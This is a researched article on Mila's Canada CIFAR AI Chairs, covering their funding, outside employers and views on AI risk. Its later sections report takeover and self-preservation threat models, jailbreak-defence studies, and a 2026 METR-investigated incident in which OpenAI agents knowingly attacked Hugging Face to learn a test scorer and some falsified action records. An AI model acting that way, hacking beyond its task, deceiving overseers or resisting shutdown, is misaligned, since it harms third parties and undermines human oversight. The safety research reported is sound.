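# The Canada CIFAR AI Chairs at Mila: Their Terms, Outside Employers and Views on AI Safety

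## The chairs, their terms and their other employers

A Canada CIFAR AI Chair is a renewable five-year research award for professors in Canada who work on artificial intelligence. The federal government funds the programme, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), in Toronto, runs it. Every holder belongs to one of three national AI institutes: Amii in Edmonton, the Vector Institute in Toronto, or Mila in Montreal. Mila's members are professors at Université de Montréal, McGill University and other Quebec universities.

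The chairholders at Mila include Yoshua Bengio, Doina Precup, Aaron Courville, Golnoosh Farnadi, Dhanya Sridhar, Blake Richards, Guillaume Lajoie, Sarath Chandar, Gauthier Gidel and David Krueger. Some of them disagree publicly about where AI is heading. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, warns that humanity is losing control of AI, while Richards, Lajoie and Sridhar argued in a 2023 essay that the fear of extinction is an illusion. Precup also runs a laboratory for DeepMind, Google's AI company, and Richards manages research at Google itself. Bengio and Gidel work with LawZero, a nonprofit safety laboratory that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025. These other employers, and the terms on which the public pays for the professors' research, are relevant to weighing what they say about risk.

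### How a professor gets a chair, and what it buys

In 2017 the federal government launched the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy and chose CIFAR to lead it. The first phase cost $125 million (sums are in Canadian dollars unless marked otherwise) and covered the chairs, the three institutes and national training programmes, according to the Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The second phase, which runs from 2021 to 2031, added money for commercialisation, technical standards and computing, and gave CIFAR $208 million over ten years for research talent and training.

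The institutes nominate candidates. *CIFAR expands Canada CIFAR AI Chairs Program to 46* (Davidson, 2019) describes how an International Scientific Advisory Committee reviews each nominee and makes a recommendation to CIFAR's board of directors before any decision. The committee for the first cohort included industry scientists from Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and Facebook, and others from Stanford, Princeton and the French National Center for Scientific Research (CIFAR, 2018).

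A chair is separate from a professor's membership status at Mila. Core academic members form the institute's main research faculty, but associate members can hold chairs too. McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*, published in November 2026, describes one new holder, AJung Moon, as a core academic member and the other, David Meger, as an associate member.

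The money mostly supports graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Holders have wide freedom in spending it and can choose problems without writing a new grant application for each one. Liam Paull, a roboticist at Université de Montréal, called the funds "unrestricted" in an interview for *Advancing AI research in Canada* (Brooks, 2025). In the same article, Gidel said that his first award let him hire a postdoctoral researcher, Quentin Bertrand, early in his career. The two then worked on the theory of iterative retraining, which concerns what happens when generative models are trained on their own synthetic output. David Rolnick of McGill said the award had supported students in risky areas that are hard to fund, and Michael Brudno of the Vector Institute mentioned access to hardware. The recipients were talking to their funder, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence, but the uses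 they describe are specific and consistent.

### Numbers, money and March 2027

CIFAR named the first 29 chairs in December 2018, and they shared $30 million, a little over $1 million each. By April 2019 there were 46, each with up to $1 million. Davidson (2019) reported in *Canada's top international AI talent grows to 80* that another 34 followed that December, bringing the total to 80 on a budget of $86.5 million. Two years later CIFAR had named 114 chairs, and 53 of the active ones were at Mila, according to Sandusky (2021) in *CIFAR and Mila name five new Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*.

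In its latest large round, on 21 May 2026, CIFAR appointed or renewed 42 chairs with $24 million. That brought the programme to 143 holders, according to Davidson (2026) in *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*. Mila got five renewals and no new appointments, while 32 of the 42 awards went to researchers at Amii.

The awards in the 2026 round work out to an average of about $570,000 each, or roughly $114,000 a year over five years. The first cohort, in 2018, averaged about $207,000 a year. The comparison is rough because averages can hide large differences between individual awards, but the typical chair seems to be worth a good deal less in 2026 than in 2018, even before adjusting for inflation.

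The May round used the last of the $162.2 million that CIFAR administers, Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors*. In July 2025, CIFAR and the institutes had asked Ottawa for another $186 million to extend the chairs to 2036, part of a wider request that Hemmadi, in *AI institutes pushed Ottawa for a $434M renewal of AI strategy*, put at $434 million. The federal budget that autumn did not include the money, paNOW reported, and the government pointed to a coming update of the national strategy. Elissa Strome, who directs the AI strategy at CIFAR, told Hemmadi, "There's no gap." She said that every current chair had funding until at least March 2027, and that CIFAR could renew awards as they ran out if the government extended the programme before then.

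On 4 June 2026, two weeks after the May round, Prime Minister Mark Carney presented the new strategy, AI for All. In the Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, ministers commit to raising the number of chairs from 130 to nearly 200. The starting figure is odd because CIFAR had just counted 143, the number also given in University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization*. Swensrude (2026), in *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*, reported about 70 more positions, which fits a start from 130, but the increase from 143 is under 60.

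Appointments under the new strategy have begun. On 16 October 2026, HEC Montréal's *Une chaire en IA Canada-CIFAR attribuée à Eva Portelance* (2026) announced that Portelance, a computational linguist affiliated with Mila, had received one of six new chairs. On 20 November, McGill University reported six new chairs, including Meger's and Moon's, in what appears to be the same round. McGill also announced a renewal for the linguist Timothy O'Donnell, which CIFAR had published in May. Both universities say the awards were made under the AI for All strategy.

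The government has decided that the programme will continue and grow beyond March 2027, and CIFAR is appointing people on that basis, so a break in the spring of 2027 now looks unlikely. How much a renewed chair will be worth, and how far past 2031 the money will last, is still open. The strategy commits to a number of chairs but not to a sum. CIFAR's *Statement on Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026) welcomed the plan and called for "sustained, long-term investment", but it gave no sum either.

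### The ten holders

The McGill Reporter's *Six McGill researchers named Canada CIFAR AI (CCAI) Chairs* lists Courville among the first chairs, named in December 2018. CIFAR's English biography, *Aaron Courville*, gives 2023 as the year of his appointment, but its French page correctly treats 2023 as the start of a new term. The McGill Reporter's list also includes Richards, whose appointment date was otherwise missing. Chandar was appointed a year later, in the December 2019 cohort.

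| Holder | University | Field | Appointed | Renewed | Posts outside the university and Mila |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Université de Montréal | Deep learning, AI safety | 2018 | 2023 | LawZero (founder); IVADO |
| Doina Precup | McGill | Reinforcement learning | 2018 | 2023 | DeepMind (head of its Montreal laboratory) |
| Aaron Courville | Université de Montréal | Deep learning | 2018 | 2023 | IVADO (scientific director) |
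| Blake Richards | McGill | Neuroscience and AI | 2018 | By July 2026 | Google (research manager) |
| Sarath Chandar | Polytechnique Montréal | Lifelong learning, language models | 2019 | By July 2026 | Indian Institute of Technology Madras |
| Gauthier Gidel | Université de Montréal | Generative models, optimisation | 2020 or 2021 (estimate) | October 2025 | LawZero |
| Guillaume Lajoie | Université de Montréal | Neuroscience and AI | 2020 or 2021 (estimate) | December 2025 | Google (visiting researcher) |
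| Golnoosh Farnadi | McGill | Fairness, responsible AI | 2020 or 2021 (estimate) | December 2025 | None on CIFAR's list |
| Dhanya Sridhar | Université de Montréal | Causality, machine learning | 2021 | May 2026 | Not established |
| David Krueger | Université de Montréal | AI safety | October 2025 | First term | None on CIFAR's list |

Some of these dates are inferences. Five-year terms that began in December 2018 and December 2019 would have ended in 2023 and 2024, but CIFAR still listed both Richards and Chandar as chairs in July 2026, so it must have renewed or extended their awards. The appointment dates for Gidel, Lajoie and Farnadi are estimates, counted back from their renewals. CIFAR announced Gidel's renewal in October 2025, and Brooks (2025) reported the other two that December in *CIFAR welcomes new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*. CIFAR does not always wait the full five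 years. It appointed Sridhar in December 2021 and announced her renewal in May 2026, about seven months early.

If CIFAR counts five years from each date, no term with a known renewal date ends before 2028. The terms of Bengio, Precup and Courville end first. Krueger and the three whom CIFAR renewed in late 2025 have until 2030, and Sridhar has until 2031. The March 2027 deadline therefore affects other holders before it affects most of these ten.

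### Who else employs them

Precup has led DeepMind's Montreal laboratory since it opened in 2017, a year before she was appointed to her chair. CIFAR's *Doina Precup* describes her as a McGill professor and a research team lead at DeepMind. Her field, reinforcement learning, is central to both her university work and the company's. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a reward.

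Richards is a research manager in Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, and Lajoie is a visiting researcher at Google. A manager answers to the company for other people's work, while a visiting researcher usually has a looser and shorter tie to it. Both men co-wrote the 2023 essay against extinction fears.

Courville has a second academic post as scientific director of IVADO, a Montreal research consortium that funds university projects, including one Moon leads on how AI regulation affects Canadian robotics. Bengio is also affiliated with IVADO, but his main commitment outside the university is LawZero, where Gidel also works. Although LawZero is a nonprofit, it gives both men an institutional stake in AI safety, the subject they speak about.

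Bengio founded Mila, was its scientific director when the first chairs were named, and still held that post in December 2021. By May 2026 the scientific director was Hugo Larochelle, a Université de Montréal professor whose chair CIFAR renewed that month. When Larochelle joined the first cohort of chairs in 2018, he was both a research scientist at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories, and an adjunct professor at the university.

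There is less information about the other four. CIFAR lists an affiliation with the Indian Institute of Technology Madras for Chandar, and only a university and Mila for Farnadi and Krueger. Sridhar came to Montreal from Columbia University. This doesn't rule out past or present company work, because CIFAR's list is an unreliable record of where people work.

In July 2026 CIFAR's list of chairs gave no company for Richards or Lajoie, and it left out Courville's post at IVADO and the LawZero posts of Bengio and Gidel. Of the ten, only Precup had a company beside her name. The list was also out of date in places. CIFAR still placed Marc Bellemare of McGill at Google Brain, which Google merged into DeepMind in 2023. It gave Google DeepMind as the outside affiliation of Jeff Clune, a Vector Institute chair at the University of British Columbia, and did not mention Recursive Superintelligence,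 the startup he recently co-founded. Hemmadi reported that the company is trying to develop self-improving AI and that its first funding round valued it at US$4 billion. The lack of a listed company is therefore weak evidence that a chair has no outside tie, though a listed company does suggest that CIFAR knew of one at some point.

Even so, the list shows that Precup's arrangement is common at Mila, since CIFAR names a company for at least six other chairs there. Joelle Pineau of McGill, who led Facebook's Montreal AI laboratory in 2018, is now at Cohere, a Toronto developer of language models. Dzmitry Bahdanau is at the software company ServiceNow and Jackie Cheung is at Microsoft. Aishwarya Agrawal is affiliated with DeepMind, Simon Lacoste-Julien works with Samsung's Montreal laboratory, and Bellemare is also at Reliant AI.

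### The argument over two employers

The programme has included chairs with company jobs from the start. The McGill Reporter's list of the 14 Mila chairs in the inaugural cohort shows six with posts in industry: Bellemare and Larochelle at Google Brain, Pineau and Pascal Vincent at Facebook, Precup at DeepMind, and Christopher Pal at the Montreal startup Element AI. The employers of five of the six also had scientists on the committee that reviewed the nominations. CIFAR's 2019 announcement also included company affiliations, listing Fernando Diaz under both McGill and Microsoft Research.

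The main argument for allowing joint posts is that they help keep researchers in Canada. Governments and CIFAR have always described the chairs as a way to recruit and retain researchers whom companies and foreign universities also want. Strome conceded to Hemmadi that Silicon Valley firms are offering a lot of money, but said that some leading researchers still choose Canadian posts for the quality of life and the network of colleagues. A chair provides around $114,000 a year for a whole research group, so it could hardly compete with such firms on money alone. A joint post makes it easier to choose Canada, because the professor keeps a company salary, and perhaps access to the company's computers, while supervising students in Montreal.

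Defenders can also point to the corporate laboratories in Montreal. Sandusky wrote in 2021 that more than 30 international technology companies, including DeepMind, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, had set up AI research in the city within a few years. CIFAR has credited its concentration of researchers with drawing such companies to Canada. That is plausible, since a company that opens a laboratory near a university presumably wants to hire people who work there. But CIFAR was describing its own programme, and companies had other reasons to come to Montreal, where Bengio's group was already famous.

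One objection to the retention argument is that Canada may not get the full benefit of the researchers it keeps. Before the 2025 budget, the institutes themselves complained to Ottawa, in a letter quoted by paNOW, that Canadian intellectual property and "the talent behind it, frequently leave the country". They were asking for money to address the shortage of Canadian startups, not criticizing professors with second jobs. But their complaint raises a problem for the retention argument, because a researcher can stay in Montreal while a California firm owns what they produce in the half of the week they work for it. Canada still keeps their teaching and university research, which is worth something.

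The other objection is about independence, and it matters more for what the ten say about safety. CIFAR has dealt with a version of it before. In 2017 it agreed a US$2.625 million partnership with Facebook, and two years later it named Siva Reddy and Pierre-Luc Bacon, both at Mila, as Facebook CIFAR AI Chairs. Davidson added that both worked in university laboratories and would "exercise total research independence". That assurance is harder to give for someone whom a company employs and can dismiss, and who may owe it confidentiality, than for professors whose research it helps to fund. A Google manager who thinks the company's models are dangerous has reasons to keep quiet that a professor with only a university job lacks, and a manager who thinks they are safe will struggle to persuade sceptics that the salary did not influence that view.

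Neither suspicion shows that a given opinion is wrong, and nor does the similar suspicion that could be raised about LawZero, to which Bengio and Gidel belong. An organisation that exists to make AI safe has less reason to exist if the danger turns out to be small. It is more useful to check whether a person held the view before taking the post and whether it changed afterwards. That requires dated statements and dated jobs, and CIFAR's public list is not enough to establish the jobs because it omits the outside posts of five of the ten holders.

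## Bengio, Krueger and Gidel: AI could escape human control

Bengio turned to AI safety in 2023, two years before he founded the laboratory LawZero, so his post there can't explain his view, and his earlier career gave him reasons to think the opposite. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an essay for the news site Transformer, he wrote that he had long minimised colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm, which he called "motivated reasoning". ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, changed his mind by convincing him that researchers were much closer than he had assumed to building capable systems that they still don't know how to control.

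Krueger is also alarmed, but mostly about a slower process. Gidel studies how to make language models harder to misuse, which is a narrower concern than loss of control.

### How an agent could come to resist people

Bengio's argument starts with the agents that leading companies are trying to build, which are AI systems that plan and act to reach goals with little supervision. At Davos in 2025, he said that agents are "where they can make the fast buck" (Fortune, 2026). In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a September 2026 post, he describes two stages of training. A model first learns to imitate an enormous amount of human writing. Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward it for solving problems, completing tasks with software tools and behaving in ways that human raters like.

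Both stages can produce goals that nobody chose. People wrote the training text while pursuing their own goals, and a model that imitates them can pick up the same patterns. Raters reward answers that please them, which are often flattering. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. Developers may specify a goal badly, so that the system follows an instruction literally but defeats its purpose. Or they may specify it well, but the system still learns a different goal that happens to produce good behaviour in training and safety tests but not afterwards. Bengio says that words such as "seek" are shorthand for this trained behaviour, and that his argument does not require AI to be conscious.

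Bengio and colleagues next argue that an agent would have reason to preserve itself, because it can't finish its task if people switch it off. Staying in operation helps with almost any goal, as do acquiring resources and gaining control over one's surroundings. An agent weaker than its operators would do best to hide a conflict with them until it could win. Bengio and colleagues point out that it would not need robots to gain power, because it could copy itself, hack infrastructure, influence leaders or pay people to work for it. They doubt that a bargain with such an agent would hold for long. People keep agreements partly because neither side can be sure of winning a fight, but a sufficiently capable AI could be sure that it would win.

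Competition makes all this harder to detect, because developers who stop for more tests risk falling behind. Each company gains from releasing the most capable system first, and governments see military advantages in AI. Bengio and his co-authors compare this competition to the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which two governments accepted a risk of nuclear war for strategic advantage. They see global coordination as the only solution.

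Bengio and his co-authors concede in 2025 that the likelihood of catastrophe is very hard to establish. They rest their case on the precautionary principle, under which people should investigate before taking a risk when the possible harm is extreme and its probability unknown. They also cite surveys in which many machine learning researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from superintelligence above 10%, but these surveys record opinion and can't settle the matter. The step about unintended goals is the best supported, since flattery by chatbots is already a familiar example. A bigger question is whether commercial agents will have the long planning horizons and freedom of action that the later steps require. Bengio and his co-authors treat agency as a matter of degree, and they list narrow knowledge, short planning horizons and limited actions as ways to reduce the danger.

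### Bengio's warnings in 2026

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. When the second edition came out in 2026, he told Transformer that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" (*The ball is in policymakers' hands*, 2026). The new evidence included early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness, such as a model recognising that it is being tested. The report also described safeguards as lagging behind capabilities.

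By September Bengio was saying that humanity is "losing control" of AI. He told the news agency AFP this after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's platform, and BNN Bloomberg published the interview as *'We're losing control,' Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). He named the destruction of humanity as one possible outcome but immediately called it "an extreme", adding that an attack that shut down a banking system would already be very serious. His position is more measured than the headline, and someone who rejects his extinction scenario could still accept a good part of his case.

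A week later, on 23 September, Bengio told the UN Security Council that governments should make developers prove to independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy. He also called for licences, compulsory liability insurance and a shared system for reporting incidents. He rejected the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, saying the race "is not a law of nature: it is the product of choices".

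In the October essay, Bengio took that argument to the companies' employees, many of whom he had trained, and asked those who prioritise safety to leave. He granted that insiders have far more information and resources than outsiders, but said that their safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the aim of shipping the next model. The obvious objection is that the companies will carry on without their most careful people. The employees can judge better than Bengio whether they have any influence worth keeping. He was also recruiting, writing that LawZero and groups like it lack "time, and people like you".

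In the same essay, Bengio also said he had never been more confident of a path to AI that stays under human control. But he has not softened his warning. In November he told CBS News, "We're racing towards huge dangers". The two statements are consistent if he thinks that a technical solution exists and that the companies are not waiting for it.

### Scientist AI

That solution is Scientist AI, which Bengio and his co-authors proposed in 2025. They divide agency into intelligence, goals and the range of actions a system can take. Scientist AI is meant to have a lot of intelligence and as little as possible of the other two.

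Its two main parts are a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine, which answers questions with probabilities. A theory gets more weight if it is simple and fits the evidence well. The inference machine averages over many theories instead of relying on the best one. The system also treats human writing as data to explain. If a text claims X, the system learns that someone wrote X and separately estimates whether X is true.

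Scientist AI is meant to help scientists do research, but its most immediate use is as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would cause harm, and blocks the action if the estimate passes a threshold that people have set.

In an invented example, an agent proposes to install a software update on a hospital's servers, and the hospital has set the threshold at a 1% chance of serious harm.

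| Theory about the update | Weight | Chance of harm if true | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works as described | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| It has an accidental bug | 8% | 5% | 0.40% |
| It has a hidden backdoor | 2% | 60% | 1.20% |
| All theories together | 100% | | 1.69% |

The guardrail blocks the update. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would have put the risk at 0.1% and allowed it. Suppose engineers then inspect the code, and the weight on a backdoor falls to 0.2% while the weight on the harmless theory rises to 91.8%. The estimated risk drops to about 0.6%, below the threshold. But that estimate may be wrong. If the plausible range runs from 0.3% to 1.4%, a cautious guardrail would use the upper figure and still block the update. The 2025 paper recommends this kind of margin when computing power is too limited for an exact answer.

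### What LawZero has raised and produced

LawZero started in June 2025 with US$30 million from donors that included the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, according to Fortune (2025). The Logic reported in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* that the Gates Foundation added a grant of undisclosed size that August, and the total passed US$35 million. On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would together provide up to $300 million, nearly twice the sum that CIFAR finished allocating to chairs in May. Bengio says he has a plan to secure billions more.

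The main scientific result so far is a mathematical one. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, asked how likely it is that training would accidentally produce a dangerous version of Scientist AI's predictor. By dangerous they mean that the predictor would cause a specified harm with more than a set probability even with the guardrail in place. They prove that, under their assumptions,

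probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of training error, before training has favoured some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If, for example, R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

The paper gives a reason to expect each number to be small. R stays low because serious harm would require the predictor to call many dangerous actions safe in a coordinated way, and random errors are rarely coordinated. C should stay low because training never rewards the predictor for what happens in the world after it answers, so nothing pushes it towards the dangerous cases. The paper calls this property consequence invariance.

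The safety case depends on C and R being small in a large neural network, which is harder to establish than the inequality. The authors have argued that they are small but have not measured them. They acknowledge that the argument could fail if a hidden goal-seeking process inside the network gave coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They reply that such steering would show up as significant prediction errors. Much also falls outside the proof, including honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and agents built on top of the predictor. The step that separates facts from claims in the training data exists only as a list of requirements. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them.

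LawZero has also published experiments on existing models. Damiano Fornasiere, Bengio and four co-authors disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while they processed a chosen sentence, then asked the models which sentence it was. All the models could easily find it, often with perfect accuracy, according to LawZero's research page. Some could also learn to tell two kinds of disturbance apart. Developers use one kind in training and sometimes add the other when a model is in use, so the researchers raise the possibility that a model could notice that it is in training. This would be a problem for safety tests, because a model that can tell training from real use could behave differently in each. The experiment did not test whether Scientist AI works. LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI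 in check?*.

### Three objections to the plan

**A non-agent can become an agent.** In their 2025 paper, Bengio and his co-authors describe how someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to reach a goal, carrying out the answer and feeding back the result. A subtler problem is that a prediction can change the world it describes. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail may start a run that makes it fail.

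To address the subtler problem, Bengio and his co-authors would train the system on a fixed set of data, give it no lasting memory between questions, and have it answer as if its prediction had no effect on the world. They rely on guardrails, security and law to prevent deliberate misuse. This is a weaker answer, especially since Bengio wrote in October 2026 that he does not expect sufficient regulation in time. Scientist AI might prevent an accidental loss of control without stopping people from causing one deliberately.

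**A guardrail makes mistakes.** The researchers propose cautious thresholds, the option of refusing to answer, and more computing power, which they expect to bring the estimates closer to the correct probabilities. But if a guardrail blocks too many harmless actions, annoyed users may raise the threshold or turn it off. More computing power also can't reveal a danger that the data contain no evidence of. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper that supports the approach, places Scientist AI inside a larger system with independent verification and operational controls, which seems more realistic than relying on it as the only safeguard.

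**The companies may not want it.** They are investing in agents because customers pay for the work agents do, and their models may advance too fast for LawZero to keep up. To address this, LawZero is beginning with a tool that attaches to existing models and need not match them in every ability. The Logic reported that LawZero hopes to work with companies such as Cohere. Bengio's policy proposals would also help, since a company that needed a licence and liability insurance would have a financial reason to buy a good guardrail. He and his co-authors also expect countries to agree on limits more readily if they can get many of AI's benefits without agents. All of this is plausible, but LawZero has not yet offered any company a finished product.

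### Krueger: losing influence without a takeover

Krueger's scenario, unlike Bengio's, does not require an AI that resists people. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Krueger, Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and three other researchers argue that humanity could lose its influence even if no AI system ever revolted.

The paper starts from the premise that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives citizens some leverage even where elections are weak. If AI can do most of this work better and more cheaply, an organisation that replaces people gains an advantage over one that keeps them. The paper compares the result to states that live on oil revenue and have less reason to answer to their citizens. Losing influence in one area also leads to losing it in others. People with less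 economic power have less say in politics, and a government that depends on AI for its revenue will hesitate to restrict it.

One objection is that people would still own the machines and could vote to tax the profits and share them out. Krueger and his co-authors think such rights are less secure once the institutions that enforce them no longer depend on human cooperation. Their case for the direction of change is more convincing than their case for the worst outcome, which requires AI to replace nearly all human work and voters to fail to respond over what could be many years.

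If the argument is right, Bengio's plan has a gap. A guardrail that checks one action at a time might allow every decision to replace an office or an army unit with AI, because each one could fall below the threshold for harm. Bengio did name a related danger, the concentration of power, as a global threat in his speech to the Security Council.

Krueger and his co-authors propose measuring how much influence AI has in the economy, culture and government, limiting it where necessary, and strengthening the ways people take part. Krueger himself goes further and has argued for an indefinite international pause in developing more powerful AI, whereas Bengio would let developers proceed once they had shown independent experts that a system was safe.

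### Gidel: robustness, and no stated view on extinction

Gidel does not appear to have said publicly how likely he thinks loss of control or extinction is. His biography on LawZero's site lists his research interests as game theory, optimisation and machine learning, and mentions earlier work at DeepMind and Element AI. He did not co-write the 2025 paper on Scientist AI or the 2026 safety case. His post at LawZero suggests that he thinks its work is worthwhile, but does not show that he supports Bengio's whole argument.

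Gidel studies how to keep language models safe when users try to get around their safeguards. The usual way to prepare models for such attempts is to search for wording that gets past the safeguards, which takes a lot of computing. In a 2024 study, Sophie Xhonneux, Gidel and three colleagues tried a method that takes less. They made small changes to the numbers that represent a text inside the model and trained it to respond safely anyway. The five models they tested, which had 2 to 7 billion parameters, resisted three established kinds of attack much better and remained useful for ordinary tasks.

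In 2025 Xhonneux, Gidel and others tried a different defence. Most safety training teaches a model to refuse, and a user who gets past the refusal may face no other safeguard. The researchers added a warning marker to the model's vocabulary and trained the model to produce it whenever its answer was harmful or about to become so. The model could then flag harm mid-conversation, and its harmless answers changed little. The method also held up better in long conversations, and when the researchers combined it with a separate harm detector, the two shared fewer mistakes.

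This work is relevant to LawZero's guardrail, which would also have to withstand people trying to fool it. The work doesn't depend on any belief about extinction, because a company worried only about fraud or weapons instructions would want the same defences.

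## Richards, Lajoie and Sridhar: the case against extinction fears, and how it has held up

In July 2023, Richards, Lajoie, Sridhar and Blaise Agüera y Arcas argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that society should concentrate on the damage AI can already do, and that this might also prevent the worst outcomes. Agüera y Arcas is a Google vice president and founded the team in which Richards is now a manager. The magazine Noema published the essay seven weeks after the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

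The title overstates the argument. The authors call extinction by a rogue superintelligence "extremely unlikely" but not impossible, and they want some research on it to continue. But they reject ranking it with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They also accept that AI could cause millions of deaths, though they think flawed systems are more likely to do this than superintelligent ones, for example if a government built unreliable AI into its nuclear weapons.

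The essay is best read as what the three thought in 2023, the year GPT-4 came out. Richards does not appear to have made a public statement on extinction since then, and it is unclear whether Lajoie and Sridhar still hold the essay's view.

### Three ways to wipe out a species

Some people fear that a superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity because more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. Richards and colleagues reply that intelligence doesn't decide which species go extinct. In the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, the rapid spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause the loss of three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. The authors add that natural selection often favours cooperation between species, and that biologists don't rank species from top to bottom.

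They then list three ways in which one species has driven another extinct, and argue that AI does not fit any of them.

| Cause of extinction | Why AI does not fit, according to Richards and colleagues | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Competition for resources | People supply AI with energy, chips and networks, and it cannot maintain itself | Full automation of mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories and data centre construction |
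| Hunting or over-consumption | AI cannot physically hunt people | Governments give AI control over weapons of mass destruction |
| Altering the environment | AI's carbon emissions are tiny beside those of computing as a whole | People greatly expand AI's infrastructure |

The authors call the changes in the last column checkpoints, because each would show people that the danger was becoming real and give them a chance to step in. Since an AI could talk people into building the power plants or using the weapons, they propose teaching people about AI and building tools against manipulation, much as companies already do against phishing. Scammers use AI to manipulate people today, so these defences would be worth having anyway.

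The argument about evolution works well against the claim that intelligent species always win, but it is less useful as a forecast. Past causes of extinction can't rule out a new one, and an AI that could copy itself between computers or write software would be unlike any species on record.

### Pascal's wager and the choice of priorities

The rest of the essay is about what deserves attention. Richards and colleagues compare the fear of extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the loss from wrongly disbelieving is infinite. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, it outweighs every other problem, however improbable it is. They point out that people don't set priorities this way. An asteroid could also end humanity, but governments spend little on preventing a strike because they think one is unlikely and have more pressing problems.

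They also ask why anyone who finds the risk plausible would not stop all AI research. They expected most researchers to recoil from the idea of stopping. But Krueger, now their colleague at Mila, wants an indefinite pause.

The harms they would put first include mass surveillance, disinformation, biased models, cyberattacks, military misuse, job losses from automation and the concentration of wealth and power. They suggest the most serious may be people using AI to manipulate other people. They propose public education about AI, more research on safety and ethics, and laws that make AI development transparent and prevent inappropriate uses. They would keep autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons. They also point to existing guidelines, such as the Montreal Declaration on Responsible AI.

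A year later, Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* answered most of these arguments without naming the essay. On Pascal's wager, he replied that the probabilities are not tiny, citing a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing harm on the scale of extinction. He also argued that the loss need not be infinite, because a large finite loss is enough to justify precautions.

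How much the risk of extinction matters depends heavily on its probability. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance amounts to 400 million expected deaths, which would put it among the world's most serious problems. A one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000, fewer than many familiar dangers cause every year. Richards and his co-authors never put a number on "extremely unlikely", and Bengio's 5% comes from a survey of opinion. The comparison with Pascal therefore can't settle the dispute, which depends on how an AI might come to threaten people and what would stop it.

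### Danger without a rival

Bengio argues that the danger is an AI that tries to preserve itself, whether or not anyone intended it to. His argument does not require AI to compete with people as one species competes with another. The 2024 post gives two reasons, besides the need to finish a task, that an AI might try to preserve itself. Someone might give it that goal, or an AI that learns to maximise a reward might take control of the reward and then have to protect it.

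According to the post, a badly worded safety rule works well when the AI can easily reach its goal within the rule, and is most likely to fail when the goal is hard to reach. The AI then has to search for a solution, and is likely to find a loophole. For example, a hospital might tell an agent to shorten the waiting list without refusing anyone treatment. If there are too few surgeons, the agent might make the booking form so long that patients give up.

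Events in 2026 gave this argument some support. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR concluded that the attack's main aim was to learn how an automated scorer graded the test. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, an extreme case of a goal that conflicts with the rules. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assignment and went ahead.

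Nothing here resembles a struggle between species, so the absence of such a struggle is not very reassuring. In their essay, Richards, Lajoie and Sridhar expected cooperation to develop between AI and people, but the agents cooperated a great deal with each other. Some even risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. Trying to pass a test is very different from trying to get rid of humanity, and the agents still ran on computers that people supplied and maintained. The cause is also uncertain. The Decoder reported in August that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour. Until someone does that, the incident is consistent with Bengio's account of how training goes wrong but does not confirm it.

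It does bear on the checkpoints, which are useful only if people notice them. METR found that agents had researched ways to alter the records of their actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but people rely on similar records to learn what a system has done. METR's findings should also be read with some caution, because its investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

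### How long would AI need people?

The essay's best argument, which does not rely on evolution, is that AI depends on people. An AI that killed the people who run its power plants would soon stop working. Richards and colleagues expected this dependence to last for the foreseeable future, mainly because robotics was advancing much more slowly than software.

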